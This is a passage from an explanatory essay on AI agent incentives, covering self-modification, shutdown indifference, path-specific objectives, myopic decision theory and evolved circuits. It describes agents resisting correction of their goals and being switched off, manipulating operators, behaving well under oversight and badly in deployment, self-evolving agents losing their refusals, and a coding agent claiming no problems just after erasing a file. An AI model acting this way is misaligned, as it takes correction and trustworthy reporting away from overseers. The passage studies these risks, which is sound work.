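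The theorem proves only that the agent may harm itself. Some of the policies that are best by the ignorant calculation never change the agent, and it has no reason to prefer the harmful ones. How often it would harm itself depends on how it breaks ties, which the theorem does not specify. The model also gives the agent unusually broad opportunities for self-modification, since it can make any change to itself at any time.

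In another respect, though, the model understates the danger. It treats the move in the world and the change to the agent as separate choices, but in a real machine they often come together. A rover that takes a short cut across rocky ground also puts its computer at risk. If the short cut saves a minute, the routes are no longer tied, and a rover that doesn't consider the damage will take the short cut every time, just as the unaware farmer pumps heavily for one extra unit of income.

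The proof also requires only that the agent's calculation leave out the effect, so the theorem applies to an indifferent agent as much as to an unaware one. If a designer removes a consequence from an agent's objective to make the agent safe, the agent won't protect that part of the world either.

### Why agents leave themselves out of their models

The standard theory describes an agent that ignores its own vulnerability. Everitt and colleagues say that agents with a "dualistic" world view, in which actions never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a dualistic agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs, and the best current theories of rational agency make this assumption.

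The clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as assuming that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. The paper compares it to a person playing a video game who watches the screen and presses buttons without ever thinking that the game might be running him.

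Removing this assumption is difficult. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else. They test it in a very simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability the agent assigns to the correct observations falls towards zero, so it fails to learn even this rule. These sequences are worst cases chosen to make the agent fail, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever produce one itself. A technical adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any environment that contains no randomness.

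Other versions of AIXI do better. Reflective AIXI, for example, can reason about agents like itself, and Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it. But it assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve its own program. A designer who wants an agent to understand its effects on itself therefore has no finished theory to build from.

### Foresight also protects a mistaken goal

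The realistic agent avoids the damage. Under Theorem 16, if an agent's initial policy is the best available by the realistic calculation, every policy it later installs will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the initial policy would have chosen.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted perfectly so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The realistic calculation includes that bad behaviour, so installing the successor scores lower than not installing it, and an agent that acts perfectly won't do it. In the chess example, the realistic agent finds the command but doesn't use it, because a future self that is happy with any result would win fewer games. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance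 of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, add that it holds with probability one, which is not strictly every case.

The utility function needs no penalty for self-modification. This is useful because some changes are good. For example, an agent might rewrite its program to run faster without changing its behavior, which a ban would prevent.

However, the agent protects whatever goal it started with. If its designers want to correct a mistake in its utility function, the agent will predict that its corrected self would pursue something else, and it will judge that future by the mistaken goal. With the numbers used earlier, it expects 5 if it keeps the goal and 0.5 if it accepts a correction that scores nothing by the old standard. The reasoning that leads it to avoid damage also leads it to resist correction. The ignorant agent expects 5 either way, so it has no reason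 to resist.

Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. Some designers want an agent to learn its goal gradually, with its utility function changing as it finds out more, but a realistic agent would want to keep its original function. It may also want to stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the score it expects, even though exploration is how it would discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

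*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a wider version of the problem. Once an agent takes into account that its surroundings can damage or destroy it and that its resources are limited, it will act to protect itself and try to get more resources, even if its designers intended neither.

The self-modification research's best argument for ignorance is that it removes every kind of avoidance, including kinds that designers would want removed, such as resistance to being changed by people. How much weight this deserves depends on how good the original goal is, since an agent should protect a good goal but not a bad one. The resistance is also inferred from the realistic calculation rather than proved, because the model covers only agents that change themselves.

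Everitt and colleagues still favour the realistic agent. They expect that it will be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, and that the chance of finding one grows with intelligence. This kind of ignorance would then be least likely to last in the most intelligent systems, where it matters most, so they think it is more reliable to build agents that don't want to make harmful changes.

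### Agents whose beliefs are slightly wrong

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that knows its environment and always finds the best action, and no real machine does either. Tětek and colleagues ask what happens without these assumptions. One of their agents still chooses perfectly by its own lights but has inaccurate beliefs: for any action, the probabilities it gives to sets of possible observations may be wrong by up to ε. They show that the most it can lose, compared with an agent that has correct beliefs, is

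2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ at 0.9 and an error of one percentage point, the loss is at most 1.65 out of a possible 10. The loss doesn't grow with time, and the ability to self-modify doesn't make it worse. The agent keeps taking the actions that look best given its almost correct beliefs, and it never installs a successor that looks worse to it.

The bound is weaker for agents that plan far ahead. With γ at 0.99, the same error of one percentage point allows a loss of 99.5 out of a possible 100. Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes within a factor of two of the bound, so such an agent could incur large losses.

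They also call these agents "ignorant," but in a different sense from Everitt and colleagues. Their agents foresee what a change to themselves would do but are inaccurate about the outside world. The agent in Theorem 15 may predict the world perfectly and still wrongly assume that its present policy will stay in charge. An agent that slightly misjudges a known channel loses a limited amount, while one that leaves the channel out of its calculation can lose everything. Improving the agent's other knowledge won't help if it still leaves out that channel.

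Tětek and colleagues also show that knowing about the channel isn't enough. They consider an agent with correct beliefs that sometimes settles for an action slightly worse than the best, giving up at most ε in expected value at the start. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the value it loses from then on can reach

ε / γ^(*t* − 1)

up to the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the worst case starts at one hundredth and grows by about 11 per cent a step, until by step 67 the agent can lose everything. The cause is discounting. A successor that will fail in 66 steps' time costs almost nothing when the agent looks at it from today, so a slightly careless agent may install it. The agent foresees the harm but gives it too little weight.

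These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. Human correction would limit the decline, but a realistic agent has a reason to resist it.

### Language models that update themselves

Today's language models don't calculate any of these values, but some systems built on them change themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve through experience, either by training on tasks they set for themselves or by keeping notes on what has worked. One coding agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model, spent three rounds on standard programming problems and wrote down the strategies that succeeded. With these notes, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent before. The share of harmful requests that succeeded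 rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although the underlying model hadn't changed.

Training on self-made tasks had a similar effect. Every model that Shao and colleagues examined scored worse on safety tests afterwards, and one model they followed through training declined gradually. After training, an agent that operates a computer clicked on fake websites designed to steal passwords, which it had previously avoided.

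Nobody asked for these changes, and the procedure that made them measured only success at the tasks. This resembles Theorem 15 because the update gave no weight to safe behaviour, so nothing protected it. But the theorem allows any change, good or bad, whereas these agents nearly always got worse. One likely reason is that refusing a request rarely counts as success, so learning from success favours agents that comply. If so, an unmeasured quality is most at risk when it interferes with a measured one, as the neighbour's water does on the farm.

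Agents can also misjudge changes they make on purpose. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models rewrote themselves over many rounds and tested the results. None of them allowed for chance in those tests, and each treated a single generated conversation as decisive. Such a model could confidently accumulate supposed improvements that leave it no better, or even worse, and its own tests would not reveal the problem.

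### Side effects in machines that people use

Cases outside the laboratory are mostly less dramatic. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues collects several from news reports and other sources. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal mess and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and sucked it in. A self-driving car swerved left and right to work out its position in the lane and rarely prompted the driver to take over, which could easily cause panic on a winding road. The car that soaks pedestrians to save time is a similar case.

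In each case the machine pursued its task sensibly, given the information it had. According to the survey, the goal itself need not be at fault. A clean floor is a reasonable goal for a vacuum cleaner, as is a quick journey for a car. The trouble comes from effects that the machines' models leave out or get wrong.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why the knowledge is missing. Designers find it hard to think of side effects in advance. Machines are used in places unlike those where they were tested, so the trouble with hair was discovered only after the vacuum cleaners went on sale in Asia. And people mind different things, so their preferences are hard to write down. In all three cases the designers lack foresight as well as the machine, so a designer who wants to rely on the machine's ignorance would have to know in advance which harms it won't cause by accident.

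Designers quickly notice a side effect that interferes with the task, because the machine fails. They can miss one that doesn't, such as a car splashing pedestrians, because the car still arrives on time and passes every test. Similarly, the unaware farmer gets the harvest she predicted and sees no sign of her neighbour's loss on her own land.

An agent that knows about a harm can't always avoid it. If every road to the destination has puddles, a car that knows about splashing still has to choose between soaking somebody and not arriving. But it can slow down, or ask its passenger how much delay is acceptable. A car that doesn't know about splashing can't weigh the harm against the need to arrive.

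People who know about a side effect can sometimes prevent it without teaching the machine anything. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this "environment shaping", in which a person rearranges the surroundings so that the unaware machine does less damage while doing its task as before. The owner of a vacuum cleaner can shut the dog out of the room. On the farms, a water authority could charge 2 for anything above moderate pumping. The unaware farmer would then expect 10 from moderate pumping, compared with 9 from the next best option and 6 or 8 at the boundary, depending on whether the charge applies there, so she would pump moderately either way. The selfish farmer would still earn at least 16 at the boundary, and only a charge of more than 8 there would stop her.

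An advantage of ignorant agents is that they are easy to steer, because they don't see what they would gain by resisting. But someone else must know about the harm and control the surroundings. The survey adds that this approach doesn't suit machines whose models change often. Designers can also collect feedback from users and teach the machine about its side effects, but then it is no longer ignorant.

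The self-driving cars that waited for gulls in Boston show a different drawback of ignorance. Their goal of not hitting obstacles was good, and they harmed no one, but they got stuck because they did not know that edging forward would make the birds move. Using that knowledge would be deliberate exploitation of a harmless kind. The same kind of knowledge would let a badly designed car push through a crowd of pedestrians, so a designer who removes it to protect pedestrians also leaves the car stuck behind gulls.

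News stories like these show that ignorance causes harm, but not how the same machine would have behaved with better information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues come closer to testing this directly in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). They studied AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. From 290 public reports of agents misusing files, they examined the 207 that described actual harm or a working attack. The agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68 per cent of the cases where its reaction was recorded. One agent said there had been no problems just after erasing a file.

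They then built 11 small software projects in which the user asked for something routine, such as checking the code for errors or clearing out old files, and the command that did it also destroyed something valuable. In some projects the agent could discover this by reading a short script, but in others the destructive part was inside a compiled program that is hard to read.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Microsoft's Copilot each avoided the harm in one of the 11 projects. Both times, the agent inspected the command before running it, by taking the compiled program apart or reading the scripts, and then asked the user whether to go ahead. Google's Gemini caused the damage in nine projects and failed to run the command in the other two. OpenAI's Codex asked for permission every time, but only because a safety barrier had blocked the command, and its requests gave the user no hint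 of the hidden damage.

Zhong and colleagues then ran Claude Code again on a file system of their own design. After each command, the file system showed the agent which files had changed and let it return to an earlier state. They did not tell the agent to look for damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 projects. In one, it saw that a tool for tidying code had deleted documents, returned to an earlier state, read the script and concluded that the tool was destructive.

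The model and its instructions were the same in both runs, so the difference came from what the agent could see and undo. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing from the effect of undoing. The sample is also small, at 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines. The agent learned of the harm after causing it, in a copy the user had not yet approved, so the test measures correction more than foresight. Even so, it is good evidence that the agent had the motive to avoid harm and lacked only the information.

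In the other three projects the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a script that prepared a program for release had copied the source files to a new folder and deleted the originals, and the agent took this for normal practice. In another, an installer had overwritten the user's settings, and in the third, a repair tool had reset them. Both times the agent thought the new settings looked right. In all three projects it knew what had happened to the files but didn't know that the user would mind.

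## The case for keeping the knowledge and removing the incentive

A designer can also try to separate what an agent knows from what it pursues, by deliberately building something like the indifferent farmer. That farmer pumps heavily, as the unaware farmer does, but she knows about the underground water, so anyone who asked her could find out why the neighbour was losing crops.

She also lowers his water without trying to, so supporters of the third view wouldn't rely on indifference here. They recommend it only for things that are hard to harm by accident.

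### Reading incentives from a diagram

These researchers draw a causal influence diagram to see what to remove. Its arrows show what affects what, and its nodes represent the agent's decision, its utility, and other relevant factors. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that recommends how many calories somebody should eat. The decision is the calorie intake and the utility is the person's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker, but the system can see only the step count.

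Under their definition at that time, an agent had an incentive to intervene on anything it would gain from controlling if it could. The calorie system therefore has an incentive to control physical activity, although nothing it does in the diagram affects how active the person is. Members of the same group soon found the definition too broad. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note that a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once.

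Their replacement covers only what the agent can influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call it an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable *X* if influencing *X* is a means by which it raises its utility. More exactly, whichever of its best policies the agent follows, there is some other decision *d* for which

E[ utility if *X* alone were as it would be under *d* ] ≠ E[ utility ]

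given what the agent observes. On the left, the agent still makes its best decision and everything else follows from that, but *X* takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen *d*.

Carey and colleagues describe a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose a recording would raise the average mark by 5 points because students could watch it again, but lower it by 8 because fewer would attend. Her best decision is to keep the lecture offline. If she did so but attendance still fell to the level that a recording would have caused, the average mark would drop by 8. She therefore has an instrumental control incentive on attendance. She has none on student illness, which affects the marks but doesn't depend on whether she puts the lecture online.

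In this case the incentive is a reason to leave attendance alone. The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers reasons to avoid an effect as well as reasons to seek it, so a designer who removes the incentive removes both.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on *X* if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. If no chain runs from the decision to *X*, the decision doesn't affect *X*, and if none runs from *X* to the utility, *X* doesn't affect the utility. In either case, replacing *X* with the value it would take under another decision doesn't change the utility, so there is no incentive. Conversely, they show how to choose numbers for any diagram with the full chain so that the incentive exists.

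A designer can therefore rule out an incentive from the diagram alone, without knowing how large any effect is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram cannot show that an incentive is present or how strong it is.

The definition leaves out side effects. A driver who wants only to arrive on time has no instrumental control incentive on the air, because no arrow runs from the air to the arrival time, but every route the driver might take pollutes it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives that a given setup creates. To remove an incentive, designers have to change the objective or the agent's surroundings.

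### Scoring an action as if the channel were closed

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. It may, for example, show posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional user is easier to predict. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward.

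Koen Holtman, a researcher who has worked on similar designs, gives an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman (2021). A system suggests five posts in a row, and the user either clicks on each one or leaves the site. The user clicks on a post about cats half the time and on a first post about pandas 40 per cent of the time. But a user who reads one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one.

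Five cat posts earn 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or about 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, so a system that maximises real clicks shows pandas. The redesigned system scores the panda posts as if the user's opinions never changed, which gives 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on, or about 0.66, so it shows cats. Its predictive model still includes the fact that panda posts create panda enthusiasts, but that fact no longer raises their score.

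Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a general method and set out when it should work. They call a part of the world manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it, and stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Their example is a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if somebody fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type a command before deleting their files protects the files from accidents but not from an intruder.

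The method is meant for parts of the world that an agent can manipulate and for which a reward is hard to write. A reward may be hard to write because people disagree about which political beliefs are better, or think it wrong for a machine to favour any. The law may also forbid the agent to influence something, such as a market price. And a reward function cannot reliably punish an agent for tampering with it, because the altered version may no longer contain the punishment.

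Leaving the protected state out of the reward is not enough to remove the incentive to change it. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into the river, which gives 0 and clears the short route. The reward doesn't depend on the person, but an agent that maximises reward barges first and then takes the short route for 10.

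Their remedy is called a path-specific objective. It scores an action *a* by

path-specific value of *a* = E[ U(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) ]

Here U is the total reward, *Z* is the protected part of the world, and *ā* is a default action that the designers choose. *Z*(*ā*) is how the protected part would have developed if the agent had taken *ā*. The ordinary objective would use *Z*(*a*), which is how the protected part develops after the agent's actual action *a*. Both assume that the agent follows its expected policy afterwards.

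In the ice cream example, the calculation holds the protected state, the person's position, fixed. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0 because the person still counts as being in the way. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues compared the agents by the reward they collected and by a corrected score that subtracts 11 points for barging. They also tried a version of the path-specific agent that made a random move 10 per cent of the time.

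| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10 per cent random moves | Takes the long way, unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then sees that the short way is clear and takes it for 10 points, which is why its average reward is above 1. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what a designer would want, because the agent responds to the world as it finds it and never uses the person as a means. An agent with no model of the person's position could not respond like this. But the path-specific agent also has no reason to pull the person out, and it gains reward from the accident.

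In this simple world, the designers could have written the 11-point penalty into the reward and would not have needed the method. The corrected score is meant to show that the agent behaves well even though nobody told it the penalty for barging.

The designers must also decide how the protected part would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy policy, which requires a good simulation of the whole system. If the designers know only how the protected part tends to change by itself, they can use that rule. Otherwise they can hold it at its present value, which works if they expect little change. If a user's political opinions are shifting anyway as an election approaches, holding them fixed would mean predicting clicks from opinions the user no longer has.

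The chosen default must not depend on the agent's present action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach, including one in which an agent judges the future with a frozen copy of its reward function so that it gains nothing by tampering with the original.

In all of these designs, the designers may hold the knowledge instead of the agent. They simulate what would have happened by default, and the agent learns only which actions scored well. Farquhar and colleagues note that the method can work even when the agent cannot observe all of the protected state, as long as the designers know it.

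*MONA* (2025) uses the same diagram test for a different purpose, to stop an agent from setting up a reward many steps ahead by means its designers would not accept. The method trains the agent on each step's immediate reward plus an approval score for that step. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while an agent trained with MONA has one only on the state and rewards that its action produces immediately.

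### Indifference to a shutdown instruction

The incentive that designers have tried hardest to remove is an agent's incentive to influence a person's decision to switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has this incentive, because it does better if it keeps running. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares several methods of removing it.

The older method, called utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward when somebody tells it to stop. The designers set this reward so that the agent neither seeks the instruction nor avoids it. But the agent plans as if the instruction will never come, so it may build helper programs that nobody can stop.

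Causal indifference, an idea due to Jessica Taylor, avoids this problem. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[ normal utility | do(continue) ] + E[ shutdown utility | do(stop) ]

The "do" means something outside the agent's control sets the instruction. The agent prepares for both instructions but treats its behaviour as having no effect on which one it gets. This is a path-specific objective with the instruction as the protected state. Because the agent gives weight to the case in which it has to stop, it has a reason not to build helpers that would keep running.

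*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) raises two objections to Taylor's own idea. Suppose a hidden mechanism very occasionally jams the stop button, and equally rarely presses it, and the AI cares only about those cases. The AI has no reason to push or guard the button, since doing either makes no difference in the cases it cares about. But it also acts as if the button were unrelated to what people want, so it would accept a bet that makes sense only if that were true.

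The second objection is more serious. In some of the cases where the button jams, people have tried to press it, and when the AI carries on they will try to stop it by other means. Taylor's example is bombs. The AI does care about those cases, so even with no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, it has a reason to prevent the attack in advance, perhaps by psychologically manipulating people.

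A commenter on a related proposal, *Stop button towards a causal solution*, imagines an AI that gives weight to people's wish to stop it only when an outside intervention has caused that wish. The AI does something that frightens its operators, and they go to press the button. It locks the doors and explains that it does not care about their wish to stop it, because that wish has ordinary causes.

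Carey and Everitt ask what would make causal indifference safe. They prove that an agent's expected benefit to a person is at least zero if the agent has three properties. It must be obedient, shutting down whenever it is told to. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever their information implies that stopping would be better. And it must be cautious, so that people can always shut it down without making themselves worse off.

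Carey and Everitt then prove that causal indifference produces such an agent if some obedient policy is available and the policies that causal indifference selects already ensure vigilance and caution. The proof therefore establishes only that the agent will stop when told to, given a large enough penalty for ignoring a stop instruction. They assume that the person will give the right instruction, and they show by example that this assumption can fail.

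In their example, a person is equally likely to want the agent to stop or to continue. The person asks for what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask for shutdown when they want it. Manipulating them also gives the agent extra reward unrelated to the instruction. A causally indifferent agent manipulates the person to get that reward, since its objective treats the instruction as something it cannot affect. It still obeys every instruction it receives, but sometimes the person wants it to stop and doesn't say so, and then they lose 4 points. On average they end up with −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down at the start.

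The agent in this example damages the person's judgement as a side effect, not in order to stay on. Removing the incentive also removed any reason to prevent that damage, as in Theorem 15.

Carey and Everitt propose a different method, in which the agent pursues its task but must be obedient and cautious and keep the person vigilant. The method works by definition if any policy can meet these constraints. However, vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the person. Designers who could fully specify that could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need of an off switch.

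### Treating other agents as beyond influence

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* goes further and closes every channel that runs through another agent's choices. LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, modifies causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the effects they cause. Before an LCDT agent decides, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to a decision by any other agent, including its own future self. It replaces each link with a fixed assumption about how that agent will behave.

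An LCDT agent ignores its influence on people's decisions only when it is choosing what to do. The rest of the time, it can keep and improve an accurate model of the world, including how people respond to what it does. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, by contrast, would hardly model people at all. An LCDT agent could know a great deal about its operators, but it could not plan to deceive them, because it would expect their decisions to be the same whatever it did.

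Proponents of this approach test it on a simple model of deception. An agent goes through training, where an overseer watches it, and then deployment, where nobody does. It cannot tell which stage it is in. If it misbehaves in training, it gets 1 point and the overseer stops it. If it behaves well in training and misbehaves in deployment, it gets 4 points. If it behaves well throughout, it gets 0.

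Suppose there is one training step and one deployment step. Always misbehaving earns 1. An agent that misbehaves with probability 5/8 at each step earns 5/8 + 3/8 × 5/8 × 4, or about 1.56, so an agent that takes the overseer into account should hide its intentions some of the time. The LCDT agent thinks that nothing it does can affect the overseer, so it sees no advantage in behaving well during training. It always misbehaves because it might be in deployment, where misbehaving is rewarded. The proponents want this result, because the overseer then discovers the bad intention while it can still be corrected.

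The restriction greatly limits what an LCDT agent can do. The proponents concede that it cannot ask a person to open a door, since it expects the request to have no effect. If a person grades its answers, it expects the same grade for any answer and has no reason to give a correct one. They suggest using it mainly to imitate a person or a group of people, which requires predicting them without influencing them. Holtman, who commented on this proposal too, expects it to work well when the reward comes from a sensor and the people nearby are only bystanders.

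LCDT also requires labels that say which parts of the world are agents. If the agent's model represents a person as many interacting nerve cells, none of which is an agent, LCDT has no link to cut and provides no protection. LCDT also doesn't rule out long-term plans whose effects don't pass through anybody's choices. Its proponents give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it assumes that its future self will probably carry on.

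An agent can also exploit people in some ways after losing its knowledge of how they react to its actions. Suppose a person is about to press one of two buttons and the agent would rather they pressed the other. It can't plan to change their mind, but it can swap the buttons' wires. It would at least have no reason to hide the swap, since it doesn't expect anyone to react.

Finally, an LCDT agent has no reason to change its own program, because it assumes that its current decision can't affect its future ones. The proponents are content with this because they assume that an agent with no preference will do whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. That assumption fails when the change comes with something useful, as it does on the rover's short cut.

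### What the designers have to know

All these methods keep an agent's knowledge of a channel from being one of its reasons for acting, but they require the designers to have that knowledge. The designers must know that the channel exists, draw it correctly and decide that it needs protection. *Incentives from a causal perspective* reports that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so a complete analysis needs one. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the relevant arrows because they built the agent and its objective. Designers do know the arrow from a click to a reward, but they are less likely to know the one from a post to a person's beliefs.

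Farquhar and colleagues list other difficulties. It is often unclear how to divide the real world into separate variables, beliefs are hard to observe, and deciding which parts of the world an agent must not use as a means is a difficult ethical question. With this method, designers don't have to say which opinions a user should have, but they must still decide that opinions need protection and that, say, loyalty to the website does not.

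Even a correct diagram may not be enough to calculate the objective. Farquhar and colleagues explain that no experiment can measure the quantity the method requires, except for effects that take a single step. Suppose a recommended post makes a user more likely to come back tomorrow. Coming back leads to more clicks, which should count, but it also gives the site more chances to change the user's opinions, and that effect should be excluded. To separate the two, the designers would need to know how much someone would click if they came back but their opinions developed as if they had not. No experiment can show this, because the same person can't both return and stay away.

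Designers can calculate the answer in a simulation, or estimate it by making further assumptions about how the effects combine. The estimates may be wrong, but they still remove the incentive as long as they don't depend on the agent's action. The errors then mainly reduce performance. Holtman thinks this loss could be large for real recommenders. Showing each user a single post is one way to learn what a user with unchanged opinions would click on, but it leaves far less data to learn from.

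The deeper objection is that influence can remain after the incentive is gone. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players to sell more equipment. Two swords work equally well, but one is flashy and costs more. A new player who loses to somebody with the flashy sword concludes that it must be better and buys it. The designers therefore score the AI by what the player would buy if the player's ranking of the swords had not changed. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, so the AI's expected score is now the same for both, and it has no reason to pick the one with the flashy sword.

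But suppose losing to the flashy sword also teaches the player a special move that works only with that sword. The AI's objective still counts sales that result from this knowledge, so the AI chooses that opponent, and the player also leaves with an inflated opinion of the sword. Armstrong and Gorman warn that when a protected variable is correlated with the utility like this, an agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating that variable. The researchers who proposed the original design agreed that a variable is not safe from an agent just because the agent has no control incentive on it, and they added "instrumental" to the name of the incentive to mark the difference.

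Safety therefore depends on the protected thing being stable. If the ice cream example also had a narrow ledge that gave 2 points but knocked the person into the river half the time, the path-specific agent would take it, because its objective treats the person as still standing on the path and 2 is more than 1. With 11 points off for each fall, the ledge would be worth −3.5 points on average.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if behaviour with no incentive behind it is safe, and that similar earlier proposals rely on this assumption without stating it. One bad example is enough to show that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for things that engineers can isolate, such as the program that calculates an agent's reward, and that it may also hold for things that already withstand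 pressure from many directions, such as political opinions.

The second case is less certain. The posts that most interest someone with a given outlook might also be the most likely to radicalise them. If so, a recommender designed only to show interesting posts would radicalise people without any incentive to do so. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, users' tastes drifted even when the system chose posts at random.

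## Whether an agent can exploit a consequence it does not model

The unaware farmer never pumps at the boundary, because she calculates a payoff of only 8. But suppose a whole district of farmers knows nothing about underground water, and a few of them happen to pump at their boundaries. Those few end the year with 18, counting the cheap land, while the others end with 11 at most. If the poorest farm fails each year, and a child of the richest farmer takes it over and farms as the parent did, boundary pumping will spread. The farmers then profit from an effect that none of them models or plans, because the practices that survive are the ones that actually earn more, whatever the farmers predicted.

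Selection can thus favour agents that happen to use a channel they don't model, and trial and error can reinforce such use within an agent's lifetime.

### A circuit that became a radio

The best-known example comes from electronics. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without them.

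He plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches, which a computer could set to connect the transistors in a great many ways. An evolutionary algorithm then tried out arrangements on the board, gave each one a score, and made new arrangements by combining the ones that scored well. The score was

score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *k* is a constant, and *f* is the average frequency over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal. A circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or below scored only *a*, so that mains hum, at 50 Hz, would not count as oscillation. Layzell had found that oscillation almost never starts by chance, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

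Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough over the short measurement to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The switch settings affected the score through radio waves in the room, but no part of the process represented this channel. The algorithm handled only switch settings and scores, the scoring formula contained no term for radio, and the transistors made no forecasts. The experiment's aim also had nothing to do with receiving signals. The radio waves could affect the result because the algorithm tested its circuits in a real room. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulated circuit can respond only to the influences its programmer has included. A designer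 can therefore accidentally select agents for using a channel when testing them in the real world, but not when testing them in a simulation that omits that channel.

The circuits also depended on their surroundings, which made them fragile. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell had earlier evolved circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them stayed plugged in, because they used it as a component. Replacing the transistors in an oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that such circuits do not always work well in new conditions.

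### Learners selected for changing their own data

The radio was an accident, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, set out to produce the same kind of effect in software. They had in mind systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their scores by predicting clicks better or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. They wanted to know when a learner meant to ignore its influence on its future data would benefit from that influence anyway. They built two very simple "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

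In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers and loses points for its squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for the current round is 0 for each. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², except that it is always 0 in the round after the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected error but removes σ² from the next round's, so it lowers the total expected error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

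The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

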